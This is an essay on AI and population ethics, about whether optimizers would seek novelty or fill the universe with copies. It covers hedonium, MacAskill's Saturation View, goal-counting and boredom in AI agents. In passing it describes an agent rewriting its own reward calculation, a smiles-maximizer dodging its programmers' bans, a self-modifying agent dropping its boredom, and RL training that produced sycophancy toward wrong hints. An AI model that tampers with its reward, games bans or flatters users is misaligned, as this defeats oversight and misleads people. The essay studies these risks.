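Their account may even favour the device. They consider a new object most interesting when it lets the agent describe what it already has more briefly, and a key does this, with 256 bits unlocking a million. They also conclude that, other things being equal, the most promising object is the one that produced progress most recently. An agent that followed this rule right after a key appeared would stay at the device.

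### Feeling that one has discovered something

*Value is Fragile* has a more extreme case. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost the full human range of enjoyable feelings but lacks the idea that the feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He calls the resulting future boring and repetitive, even though the mind feels that it is encountering incredible novelty.

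The agent with the encryption device at least learns a new key each time. This mind only has to produce the feeling of discovery, which requires no device or data, and the way that takes the fewest resources may be the same every time. Asking the mind whether it was bored wouldn't reveal the repetition, because it would sincerely report one astonishing breakthrough after another.

Schmidhuber's agent might end up in the same condition if it valued the reward number itself. It could change the program that calculates the number and stop compressing anything. If it valued actual compression, it would refuse to make that change, for the same reason that an AI devoted to titanium cubes would refuse to become one devoted to happiness. Someone who expects advanced minds to be curious could fairly reply that a mind content with false discoveries isn't curious. But then curiosity has to mean wanting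 real discoveries, and a designer has to specify what makes a discovery real and worth having.

### What people want from novelty

Newton's law helps compress observations that nobody had made when he wrote it down, while a key is useless once its stream ends. A designer could therefore reward only progress that also helps with later data, but the agent could then build a device in which each key unlocks the current stream and half of the next one. Excluding data that the agent produced itself would also exclude music and most experiments. Yudkowsky warns in MIRI's transcript that when designers forbid one bad plan, a capable agent tends to find another just outside the ban. In his example, an AI wants smiles, and after its programmers penalize giving people drugs, it makes their brains produce opiates instead.

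Looks suggests weighting some data more heavily than other data. Progress on faces, books or relationships would count for a lot, and progress on pseudorandom sequences for nothing. He thinks human curiosity works like this, and that even music and mathematics matter to people because they grew out of bodily experience. He admits that the result is less elegant. The agent's behavior would depend mostly on the weights, and somebody would have to choose them, including how to weight encrypted pictures of faces.

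Looks also mentions a difference in pace. People tend to value a reward after a delay *t* at roughly 1/(1 + *t*) of its immediate value, so they grab quick rewards and tire of them too soon. He suggests that they therefore prefer art that slows them down, even if they learn less from it overall. An agent that only added up compression progress would not share this preference, and would want the device to run as fast as the agent could take in the bits.

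A more recent approach uses a language model instead of a formula to judge what is interesting, since such models have learned a great deal about human taste. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that this works in practice. A model of this kind would probably reject the encryption device after a round or two. But they object that what teaches a human something new may not teach an AI anything, and that human intuition may be a poor guide to fields no human has explored. A curious AI that relied on human taste might ignore a new kind of mathematics because nobody had yet learned to find it interesting.

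## Hedonium and whether a universe of copies would be good

Some philosophers think a universe full of copies could be the best universe possible, provided the copies were happy enough. Several standard ethical theories lead to the same conclusion, although few of the people who developed them were thinking about copies. People who imagine such a universe usually assume it would be a terrible waste.

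The word "hedonium" comes from a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*. Shulman also defined "dolorium", its opposite, as resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible. "Utilitronium" often means the same as hedonium, but it can also mean matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian regards as ultimately valuable, which might be satisfied preferences instead of pleasure.

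### The case for hedonium

Classical hedonistic utilitarians believe that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so for them the best outcome is the one with the highest total of pleasure minus pain. This goal is additive, so it favours endless copies of whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of resources.

A hedonist wouldn't count the sameness of the copies as a defect. *Precis of the Feeling of Value* argues for hedonism on the grounds that people get their whole idea of intrinsic goodness from how pleasure feels. If that is right, a pleasure is good because of a quality that is fully present whenever someone feels it. A trillion identical pleasures in other galaxies wouldn't change how that pleasure feels, so it is hard to see how they could make it less good.

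The philosopher David Pearce makes a more direct appeal. He founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998 and is best known for wanting to abolish suffering through technology, according to EA Forum's *David Pearce*. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) accepts that utilitronium appeals to almost no one, partly because people feel that the bliss wouldn't be theirs. But he points out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. He asks whether anyone would want a pleasure many times stronger to stop if it could go on indefinitely.

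This argument addresses the worry about losing oneself better than the worry about sameness, since someone can wish a holiday were longer without wanting it to replace the rest of life.

Pearce also writes that classical utilitarianism would require a technologically advanced civilization to send out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light to convert our galaxy, then the surrounding cluster and supercluster, into utilitronium. The accelerating expansion of the universe would probably stop the probes from going much further. Because a utilitarian should value future pleasure as much as present pleasure, people would have a duty to work towards this even if it were thousands of years away. The duty would include converting humans and animals, so Pearce wonders whether classical utilitarians are a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarians, who want only to end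 suffering and would have no duties left once they had done so.

Pearce himself prefers "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which everyone is always happy but some things still feel better than others. An intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news, and constant maximum pleasure would carry no information. A mind in that state would probably not maintain itself for long. This is a good reason for the minds that run a civilization to have gradients, but they could look after other minds that enjoy uniform bliss.

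He suggests a compromise along these lines, in which utilitronium fills the universe except for a small region where people go on living varied lives. He thinks most people wouldn't mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. But they might well object to converting every other galaxy, because of what else those galaxies could have contained.

The strongest objections to a universe of copies come from people who consider what a pleasure maximizer might build. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* gives the example of a person about to propose marriage. Repeatedly simulating only that person's state of mind and the answer "yes" would probably take far less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. Simulating an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold might produce the most pleasure for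 a given amount of computation.

A hedonist could reply that pleasure may require something like a human life, with memories and plans. But anyone who finds this reassuring seems to care about human life for its own sake. If only pleasure mattered, it would make no difference whether the pattern that produced the most pleasure was a human life or a butterfly. Some hedonists accept this, and their position is consistent.

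### How two mild principles favour copies

Views other than hedonism can also favor a universe of copies. William MacAskill shows why in the April 2026 draft from Forethought, which grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history.

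MacAskill finds Variety better. But almost all prominent theories of population ethics, which compare outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people, accept two principles that together imply the opposite:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for at least one of them and worse for none, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

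Suppose Variety contains just three people, a painter with welfare 10, a sailor with 9 and a mathematician with 8. The argument then has three steps:

1. Raise the sailor and the mathematician to 10 while keeping their lives as different as before. By Pareto, this new world is better than Variety.
2. Compare the new world with one that contains three identical painters, each at 10. Both worlds have three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
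3. The three identical painters are therefore better than Variety.

Neither principle favours sameness in itself. If the sailor and the mathematician had started at 10, the varied world and the world of copies would have tied. The world of copies ranks higher because one life is slightly better than the others, and neither principle counts what is lost by repeating it. Total and average welfare are also higher in the world of copies. Even a concern for equality favours it, since the copies are all equally well off.

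One response is to deny that the copies could all be as well off as the original. A reader of MacAskill's replies to comments on the Forethought draft suggested that relationships may contribute to welfare in themselves, and that a relationship with one's own clone might be worth less. In that case, the best thing to copy would be a community instead of a person, though this would still be repetition. The reader found this much less disturbing, and didn't think that endless copies of an improved Earth would obviously be worse than something more varied.

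### The Saturation View

MacAskill would rather give up both principles in their general form. He accepts that people may value variety because it helps them learn, or because they aren't sure what is good and want to hedge, but he doesn't think these reasons fully explain its appeal. He imagines a moment more wonderful than anything anyone has yet experienced, which never happens because a very slightly better one fills the world instead, and this seems to him a tremendous loss.

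He also appeals to examples from art and achievement. The first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to have added more to the world than each replica has, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. A sceptic could reply that pleasure may not work the same way. *Population ethics and the value of variety* makes a similar distinction. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once, but a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and wrote it again would be in something closer to a horror story.

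The Saturation View is MacAskill's attempt at a theory of the value of variety. Each additional happy experience of a given type adds less value, and less still if there are already many experiences of similar types. He compares possible experiences to points on a colour wheel in a dark room. Each happy experience adds current to the lamp above its own point and to the lamps nearby. The first few experiences of a kind brighten their area noticeably, but the brightness levels off as more are added. The value of the world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for suffering.

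His toy model uses the earlier three-by-three grid, in which a cell that receives *x* units has value *x*/(*x* + 1). The eight outer cells stand for types of experience with substantial welfare, and each such experience divides its welfare equally between its own cell and the neighbouring ones. The middle cell stands for experiences that are barely good or barely bad.

Suppose a civilization can produce 90 units of welfare. If it puts them all into one type in the middle of an edge, six cells receive 15 units each and the other three stay dark. The world is worth 6 × 15/16, or about 5.63. If the civilization instead spreads the 90 units evenly over the eight outer types, every cell receives some:

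| Cells | Units received by each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 corners | 6.56 | 0.868 | 3.47 |
| 4 edges | 11.25 | 0.918 | 3.67 |
| Middle | 18.75 | 0.949 | 0.95 |
| Whole grid | 90 | | 8.09 |

Just 20 units spread evenly are worth about 6.04, which is above the ceiling of 6 for a world with only one type. Variety hardly matters when welfare is scarce. A total of 0.09 units is worth 0.0887 if it is all in one edge type and 0.0890 if it is spread evenly.

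The toy model's grid is so small that two kinds of experience can cover it, which MacAskill would not want in the real theory. If the civilization puts 45 units into each of two opposite edge types, their light covers the whole grid. Because the formula gives more value to greater coverage, that world is worth about 8.11, slightly more than the world with all eight types. MacAskill says that in the full theory each type should reach only a tiny part of the wheel, so that covering it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

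The ceiling on value also helps with older problems in population ethics. The total view, which adds up welfare, implies that enough lives barely worth living are better than any given number of wonderful ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In the toy model, barely good experiences light only the middle cell, so no number of them can be worth as much as 1. The ceiling also rules out some reckless gambles. Because no outcome is worth more than 9, a civilization that could be sure of a world worth 8.09 should not take a gamble that might leave it with nothing unless the chance of success is at least about 90%.

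MacAskill admits that he chose some of this structure because it gives the answers he wants, and he thinks careful moral judgment can justify this. He also accepts that the view allows a different version of the Repugnant Conclusion if it counts experiences instead of whole lives. Each life in a huge population could contain great joys and great sufferings that almost cancel out, leaving it barely worth living, and the population's joys could still light up the whole wheel. He doesn't find this version repugnant.

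### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better.

MacAskill replies to the Forethought draft's critics that the value lies in the pattern as a whole. By Thornley's standard, art, knowledge and the natural environment would also have no value beyond what they do for someone. That implication won't persuade people who already think only welfare matters to reject the standard.

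His other reply compares the universe to a single life. Most people who could live extremely long lives would choose many wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated, even if they could never get bored. Some moments of the varied life would be less good than the perfect one, but it would be odd for the person to complain during them. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people don't matter in themselves. If so, MacAskill argues, the preference for variety within a life should also apply across lives.

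Thornley's objection exposes the main weakness in comparing the universe to a single life. Someone who spends Saturday differently from Friday is the same person on both days and can value the combination, but two people in distant galaxies don't share a life. A reader of *Population ethics and the value of variety* illustrated this with a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and ten different ones. The eleven could reasonably say that there are more of them, and that each of their lives matters as much to its owner as anyone else's. Another reader thought that identical people might prefer to save someone different. A third pointed out that people also want some things in their lives to stay the same, such as their religion, so treating the universe as one life could favour sameness as well as variety.

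Some readers simply felt that Homogeneity was better. MacAskill calls this "totally fair" and says his view probably won't persuade them. He asks them to consider the choice between variety and repetition within a single life, and to remember the total view's other problems. The first suggestion won't help with people who would gladly repeat their best experience forever, and Carlsmith has several friends like that.

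### Aliens, ancient Egypt and infinite worlds

A theory is separable if its ranking of options never depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect. The total view is separable, but the Saturation View isn't. Suppose that poetry and deep-sea diving are opposite edge types in the toy grid, and that a civilization can create either 12 units of welfare from poetry or 10 from diving. On the Saturation View, the poetry is worth 4 and the diving 3.75 in an otherwise empty universe. If aliens far away already have 90 units of welfare from poetry, the civilization's poetry would add only about 0.04, while diving would add about 1.89. The view then implies that the civilization should choose diving, even if it never learns that the aliens exist.

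Many people find it strange that the right choice could depend on aliens, or on how the ancient Egyptians lived. MacAskill answers in the Forethought draft that any theory on which variety matters must have this feature, since whether a thing adds variety depends on what else exists. He also tries to limit the consequences. If each experience reaches only a tiny part of the wheel, most lives don't affect the value of most others. And if brightness rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, the theory agrees with the total view in ordinary cases. He adds that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem quite natural to take them into account.

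Infinite worlds raise a harder problem. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible experience may already occur infinitely often somewhere. In that case, nothing anyone did could improve the collection of experiences as a whole.

The total view also has trouble here, because adding a happy life to an infinite sum leaves the sum infinite. The Saturation View does better when only part of the wheel is full. For example, adding a few very different happy lives to infinitely many copies makes the world better. When the whole wheel is full, MacAskill prefers to solve the problem with hyperreal numbers, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. One more happy life would then improve the world by an infinitesimal amount.

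That keeps the ranking sensible, but it makes ending a famine infinitesimally valuable. People who gave some probability to a finite universe would base their choices almost entirely on that possibility, because their actions could have more than infinitesimal value only if the universe were finite. Their decisions would probably be reasonable, but the reason behind them would be odd.

### Varied and repeated suffering

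MacAskill weakly feels that a variety of tortures is worse than the same torture repeated, which would parallel the view that a variety of joys is better than the same joy repeated. He notes that Dante's hell and the Buddhist hells contain many different torments, although Sisyphus pushing his boulder uphill forever suggests that monotony can be part of the horror.

He says critics can adopt a version of the view with many types of good experience and only one type of bad experience, so that variety in suffering makes no difference. But this version doesn't answer the objection he considers strongest, which he calls "cheap suffering".

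The objection applies whenever the badness of suffering levels off. Suppose six cells of the toy grid already contain a million units of suffering each. Adding any amount of the same suffering could make the world worse by at most about 0.000006, while adding a single life with a welfare of 0.001 would make it better by about 0.001. Creating that life together with another trillion units of the same suffering would therefore count as an improvement.

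MacAskill could avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit. But then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh an almost certain utopia, and he proposed the view partly to avoid such conclusions. He argues that anyone who limits how bad the world can be and maximizes expected value will face something like cheap suffering. That seems right, but it is a reason to doubt all such theories, including his. It might also lead someone to accept limits on the value of happy copies but not on the badness of pain.

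### A narrow target

In his replies to critics of the Forethought draft, MacAskill argues that the Saturation View makes the best future a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and diverse lives could miss most of what is possible if all of them were recognizably human, because it would leave out alien minds and AI systems unlike us. He presents this as support for Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, which Grace doubts.

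How much would be lost depends on two unknowns. One is how much of the wheel belongs to experiences that humans and their descendants couldn't have. MacAskill leaves this partly to moral judgment, so someone who cared little about alien forms of joy could give them a small area. The other is how much welfare a civilization can produce. If brightness rises almost in proportion to welfare until an area is nearly full, a civilization that never comes close to filling the human area loses very little by staying within it.

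Variety may also be hard to achieve without cooperation. MacAskill imagines many future people who each seek the best life for themselves and all settle on much the same one. Each would have chosen well, but the world would be full of near-copies. If they also valued variety, they might all prefer an agreement under which different groups lived differently.

### Do exact copies add anything?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that two identical happy minds contain twice as much pleasure as one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, examines whether this is true. If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there could be two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or one experience with two physical bases, a view he calls Unification.

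Bostrom defends Duplication partly because Unification implies that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would cause no additional pain. In an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists already, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with this consequence. Bruno, a participant in a 2008 mailing-list discussion, called the argument "wishful thinking", and an unwelcome conclusion can indeed be correct. But anyone who finds Bostrom's argument convincing should be equally worried about the Saturation View, because its simplest version also implies that nothing we do matters in an infinite universe.

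He has another argument that doesn't depend on ethics. Measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang put its temperature at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 through error or hallucination. We can trust our reading because observers who see the true value vastly outnumber those who don't. If identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of seeing 2.7 exists once, and so does each possible experience of seeing 3.1. Experiences of seeing the true value would then no longer be more common, and we could learn much less about the world from observation.

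Unification would also make consciousness depend on distant events. Your brain might start producing a new experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because another brain had already been in its next state.

Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind. Someone then divides every wire and component in two along its length with a thin sheet of insulation. Each half can now carry out the whole computation independently, and Bostrom concludes that there are two experiences where there was one, even though only insulation has been added. A pleasure maximizer that agreed with him would therefore have a reason to build hedonium from components as thin as physics allowed.

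If Unification is true instead, a pleasure maximizer gains nothing from exact copies, but small differences are enough. MacAskill points out that changing the shade of a background object would create a new experience with its full value. The maximizer would never run out of such variations, as with the game level whose pixels vary by a shade. It would fill space with minds that were all technically different but that a human visitor would still call copies.

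These theories disagree about the value of one more happy experience when a great many of the same kind already exist:

| | Exact copy | Tiny variation | Very different experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view with Duplication | Full value | Full value | Full value |
| Total view with Unification | None | Full value | Full value |
| Saturation View | Very little | Very little | Nearly full value |

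Only the Saturation View gives a strong reason to create something that people would recognize as new.

### Repeating a pleasure within one life

Some philosophers think it matters whether a repeated experience belongs to one continuing mind. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) holds that a person's well-being depends only on pleasures and pains. But he says that purely repeated pleasures, which bring no new quality of pleasure into the person's life, add nothing to well-being in themselves.

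Bramble uses this to answer a well-known objection to hedonism. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a man called Porky, who spends many years happily having sex with pigs and never suffers or gets bored. Porky's life doesn't seem to go very well, however long it lasts, but a hedonist who adds up pleasures has to say that a long enough life of this kind would go better than a normal human life. Bramble can say that after a while Porky's pleasures only repeat earlier ones, whereas love, learning and art keep bringing new ones. Chris Heathwood suggested giving Porky new farms, new animals and drugs, but Bramble replied that most of these would be new ways of getting the same pleasures.

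Everyday enjoyment is the obvious difficulty for this view, which seems to imply that the hundredth cup of morning coffee is worth nothing. Bramble answers that many such pleasures are subtly new, because the drinker's taste develops or the company changes. Others are useful because they refresh people and help them reach new pleasures. These replies cover many real cases, but they don't explain why a pleasure identical to an earlier one, and leading to nothing else, would be worthless to the person enjoying it.

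Timmerman and Pereira (2019) call Bramble's principle the Non-Repetition Requirement and raise a problem about pain. If repeated pains also add nothing, a life of eternal pleasure could be just as good for a person as a life of eternal suffering. If repeated pains do count, Bramble has to explain why pain and pleasure differ so much. Accepting that repeated pains count seems less bad, since few people would say that a second hour of torture doesn't matter.

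Bramble's principle would rule out hedonium made from one mind that repeats the same bliss forever, even if something erased its memory each time. But the principle is about what is good for each person, so it doesn't rule out hedonium made from a new mind for every moment of bliss. Objecting to that version requires a principle that applies across lives, like MacAskill's.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, takes nearly the opposite position. He imagines a universe that ends and then repeats exactly, with the same people living the same lives. The second run might add as much value as the first, less, or none, or it might even make things worse.

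Schwitzgebel argues that repetition adds value. He imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, delighting each time in the same stones and the same passing fish. If someone told the fish that it had done all this before, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to, however many laps it had completed. He allows that the first lap may be special and later ones worth less, but he doesn't think their value is zero.

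Schwitzgebel's goldfish example is a strong argument against Bramble, because each lap is good for the fish while it lasts. It is less helpful for judging hedonium, because the fish's only alternative to another lap is stopping, and almost anything pleasant is better than nothing. A civilization with limited energy has to choose between repeating a good experience and creating a new one, and the example doesn't settle which is better. One could agree with Schwitzgebel about the fish and still think that filling a galaxy with identical pools would be a poor use of it.

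### Can intelligence settle the question?

A machine that chose identical happy lives could be following an argument that careful people accept, so its choice alone wouldn't be evidence that it was stupid. The argument from Pareto and Anonymity is valid, and the principles looked harmless to most people who worked on them. MacAskill avoids the conclusion by giving weight to variety, which changes what he counts as good. Thornley understands that option and still finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. People who expect a superintelligence to see that endless repetition is worthless need to say what it would notice that human defenders of repetition have missed.

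There might be a moral truth here that a better mind would discover and act on, but it could support either side. If the argument in *Precis of the Feeling of Value* is sound, a mind with more insight into pleasure might become more confident that nothing else matters. People who rely on moral insight to preserve variety are assuming that their own moral view is correct.

That some people defend hedonium is weaker evidence about how minds behave. Pearce thinks that utilitronium can motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser", and even a philosopher who accepts the case for it will probably still get bored, read new books and want to see what happens next, because people's theories rarely control everything they do. An optimizer whose only terminal value was total pleasure would have no competing taste for novelty.

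## How common repetitive goals are among possible and likely agents

An optimizer that wants only pleasure has no reason to seek novelty, but it is only one possible agent. Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* that the "vast majority" of possible optimizers would mostly repeat their best option. Whether he is right depends on how one counts goals.

### Picking a goal at random

Suppose the whole future is a string of 100 bits, and a goal is a rule that gives every string a score. Call a string repetitive if it consists of the same 10-bit block ten times in a row. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, are repetitive.

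If we pick a goal by giving each string its own random score, every string is equally likely to get the highest score. The chance that the highest-scoring string is repetitive is therefore 2¹⁰/2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁷.

If we instead give each of the 1,024 possible blocks a random score, and score a string by adding up the scores of its ten blocks, the best string is always the best block repeated ten times (unless two blocks tie for best). So the share of goals that lead to repetition rises from almost none when we score whole strings to all of them when we score blocks. Scoring parts of other lengths gives results in between.

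| Length of the parts with random scores | Best string | Chance that it is one 10-bit block repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | One part ten times | 1 |
| 20 bits | One part five times | 1 in 1,024 |
| 50 bits | One part twice | About 1 in a trillion |
| 100 bits | One part once | About 1 in 10²⁷ |

The 20-bit and 50-bit parts still lead to repetition, but of a longer pattern. An optimizer would repeat even the best 100-bit string if the universe had room for a billion such strings and their scores added up.

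But adding up scores isn't enough by itself to produce repetition. Suppose each of the ten positions in the string has its own table of random block scores. The best string then has the best block for each position, and the chance that all ten blocks are the same is (1/1,024)⁹, which is 2⁻⁹⁰ again. The earlier block example leads to repetition because its goal treats every place alike. "Make paperclips" also treats every place alike, since it refers to a kind of thing but no particular place, while "preserve the Grand Canyon" singles out one place.

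The goals that avoid repetition in these examples don't support the view that advanced agents will be curious. If every string has a random score, the best string contains ten different blocks about 96% of the time, so it looks varied. But the agent chooses that string for its score, not for its variety, and would choose a more repetitive one if it scored higher.

Yudkowsky describes a future cut off from human values as "moral noise, a universe tiled with paperclips". In the string example, noise, which has no pattern, is the opposite of a tiling, which only repeats one. People would find both worthless, so his claim that most goals lead to worthless futures is easier to defend than his claim that most lead to repetition.

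### Should simple goals count for more?

One might give simpler goals more weight, commonly by halving a goal's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A goal that scores blocks needs a table of 1,024 numbers, while one that gives each whole string its own random score needs about 10³⁰. Any single block-scoring goal therefore gets vastly more weight than any single whole-string goal.

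But there are also vastly more whole-string goals. Each extra bit doubles the number of goals and halves the weight of each, so the two effects cancel. The total weight of each kind of goal then depends only on the length of the instruction specifying which kind of table follows. That instruction can be short in either case, so both kinds get a substantial share of the total weight.

No computer could store a separate score for every possible future of the real universe, which is a better reason to leave such goals out. But some very short programs also score whole strings in a way that looks random. For example, a program could encrypt each string with a fixed key and read the result as a number. The highest-scoring string is the one that encrypts to 100 ones, and it will almost certainly have no visible pattern. Another short program could score a string by counting its different blocks,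 and an agent with that goal would want variety.

Yudkowsky doesn't say in the essay how he counts goals. His words "over and over" suggest he is imagining an agent that faces the same choice many times and adds up the results, as in the slot-machine problems. His claim is true almost by definition for agents like that, but if it is about all possible utility functions, it has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to weight them.

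### Can a utility function include boredom?

A writer on AI futures has objected that classic utility theory can't represent boredom. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. The writer's counterexample is someone who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. This person seems to prefer summer to winter and also winter to summer, which violates the conditions.

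A trader can't exploit a preference for variety in the way described by the usual argument against inconsistent preferences, which is by charging a small fee for each swap until the victim is back at the start with less money. Suppose someone has two holidays ahead and values two beach holidays at 6, two skiing holidays at 6, and one of each at 10. If they start with two beach holidays, they will pay 1 to swap one for skiing, because that takes them from 6 to 9 after the fee. They won't pay another 1 to swap back, because that would take them down to 4 after both fees.

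The preferences are consistent if an outcome is the whole sequence of holidays rather than a single holiday. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this, since it doesn't restrict what an outcome can be. A utility function could give a history one point for each different kind of experience it contains, and an agent that maximized it would satisfy all the theorem's conditions.

The writer recommends a later theory by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an action can have different consequences in different states of the world. But Savage's standard theory assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state, so it needs the same repair. The objection is correct about the common shortcut of giving each moment a fixed value and adding up the values. An agent built that way can't value a moment for being new unless the description of the moment includes what came before.

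The theory also predicts very little, because outcomes can be whole histories. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that twitches forever, for example, maximizes a function that gives that exact history a score of 1 and every other history 0. The writer compares explaining an agent's preferences by its utility function to explaining a program's behaviour by its machine code, which seems a fair criticism. Even if every superintelligence maximizes expected utility, we would need to know how it got its goals to tell whether it will repeat itself.

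### Would intelligence outgrow a dull goal?

Some people think a dull goal could never direct a great intelligence for long. Nick Land, a philosopher whose work influenced effective accelerationism, thinks intelligence improves itself by nature. Most AI theorists would say that an agent seeks knowledge and power as means to its goal. Land thinks that knowledge and power are what intelligence is really about, and that whatever isn't intelligent will eventually be consumed by something that is. Beff Jezos expresses a similar idea in terms of survival in his tweet about useless objects.

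Engineers at an AI company could build a mind interested only in paperclips, though such a mind seems unlikely to develop from nothing. How a machine becomes intelligent need not be related to its goal. The engineers could combine a model that predicts the world well with a powerful planning system, run both on an enormous amount of hardware, and give the planner a foolish goal.

Land's view is stronger as a claim about what happens next, when the machine has rivals. Suppose one AI invests all its resources in growth and grows by 5% a year, while another spends some of its resources on paperclips and grows by 4%. If they start out equal, the first is about 14,000 times as large after a thousand years. Competition therefore puts agents that want paperclips soon at a disadvantage. But it has no obvious effect on a patient paperclip maximizer, which values later paperclips as much as early ones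 and so can invest everything in growth until the competition ends and make its paperclips afterwards.

An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't necessarily seek variety either. If it measured intelligence by the amount of computation, its best plan might be to fill space with copies of the most efficient computer. The agent's other goals would determine whether those computers produced any new ideas.

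The writer who raised the objection about boredom accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but doubts that the first superintelligences will be anything like one. One reason is that different AI models tend to learn similar internal representations when trained on data about the same world, so the minds that people build may be less alien than Yudkowsky expected. But this is mainly evidence about how models represent the world, and two models with the same concept of a paperclip could still have completely different goals for how many to make.

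### Boredom as protection against loops

The same writer has a more specific reason to expect boredom in AI. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so repeating a word can make another repetition more likely. If the chance of breaking out of such a loop is 1/2 after one repetition, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three and so on, the model has about a 29% chance of never breaking out.

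Software that runs language models often includes a repetition penalty to prevent this. If the penalty in this example halves the odds of another repetition once for every repetition so far, the chance of breaking out is always above 1/2, so the model eventually stops repeating.

The writer suggests that human boredom is a similar safeguard working on several timescales at once, or perhaps a drive that increases exploration when a person stops learning. Either way, boredom is a general feature of how the mind works, unlike a taste for something specific, such as fat. Any successful AI agent built on a predictive model will almost certainly need something like it. The writer gives about a 90% chance that our AI successors will get bored, with some allowance for kinds of boredom that people wouldn't find valuable.

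Tyler argued that boredom is useful to nearly any agent, whereas this argument is about a known weakness of the machines people are building. That makes it more relevant to a forecast, and it's probably right that working agents will have some protection against loops. However, such protection is designed to stop an agent from getting stuck, not to stop it from making the same thing many times.

An agent that renames 10,000 files does almost the same thing 10,000 times, and its owner would not want it to stop after 50 because the work is repetitive. A useful safeguard against repetition has to distinguish being stuck from making progress, but progress depends on the goal, and an agent that wants paperclips makes progress with every clip it produces.

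A cruder safeguard that reacted to any repetition in the agent's own actions wouldn't prevent tiling either. The agent could design a factory, let the factory do the repeating, and move on to a new kind of mine or spacecraft. Its own work might keep changing while its factories made identical paperclips.

### Would an agent keep its boredom?

Two people in an online discussion disagreed about whether a capable AI needs boredom. One wasn't worried about a humanlike AI that never got bored, because it would be ineffective at open-ended work and so unlikely to take over. The other thought the best design would give an AI innate boredom during its "childhood" and let the boredom gradually fade to nothing, by which time the AI would have learned more flexible strategies that served the same purpose. Fear of heights is a partial parallel, since it protects people who know nothing about climbing,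 while mountaineers rely mostly on knowing which heights are dangerous.

An agent that could modify itself might remove its boredom without a designer's help. Suppose boredom prevents loops that would waste 10% of the agent's time, but also causes pointless changes of activity that take up 2%. A young agent should keep it. If the agent later learns to catch its loops with checks that take 0.1% of its time, it gains 1.9% by relying on the checks instead.

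This reasoning applies only if the agent's dislike of repetition is a means to its other goals. If training made the agent want variety for its own sake, as evolution seems to have done with humans, the agent would protect that desire like any other terminal value. The writer describes boredom as a basic reward signal, but a signal that shapes an agent during training need not become something the agent values in itself.

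### Traits that spread without being the target

Developers train most advanced AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training increases the likelihood of the kinds of behaviour that scored well. Behaviour the grader doesn't score can also become more common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in a response, *T* its average over all the model's responses, and ω the factor by which one step of training changes the probability of a response. For any trait that one can measure from the response alone, the average changes by

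ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Biologists have long used a more general version, the Price equation, to describe natural selection.

Suppose half of a model's responses explore an unusual idea, so *s* is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If exploratory responses tend to score better, a training step might multiply their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance between *s* and the multiplier is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of exploratory responses rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded exploration itself. The share would fall if exploratory responses scored worse, as they might if they were longer and the grader penalized length. If no responses explored, training could not select for exploration.

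Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, using a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests.

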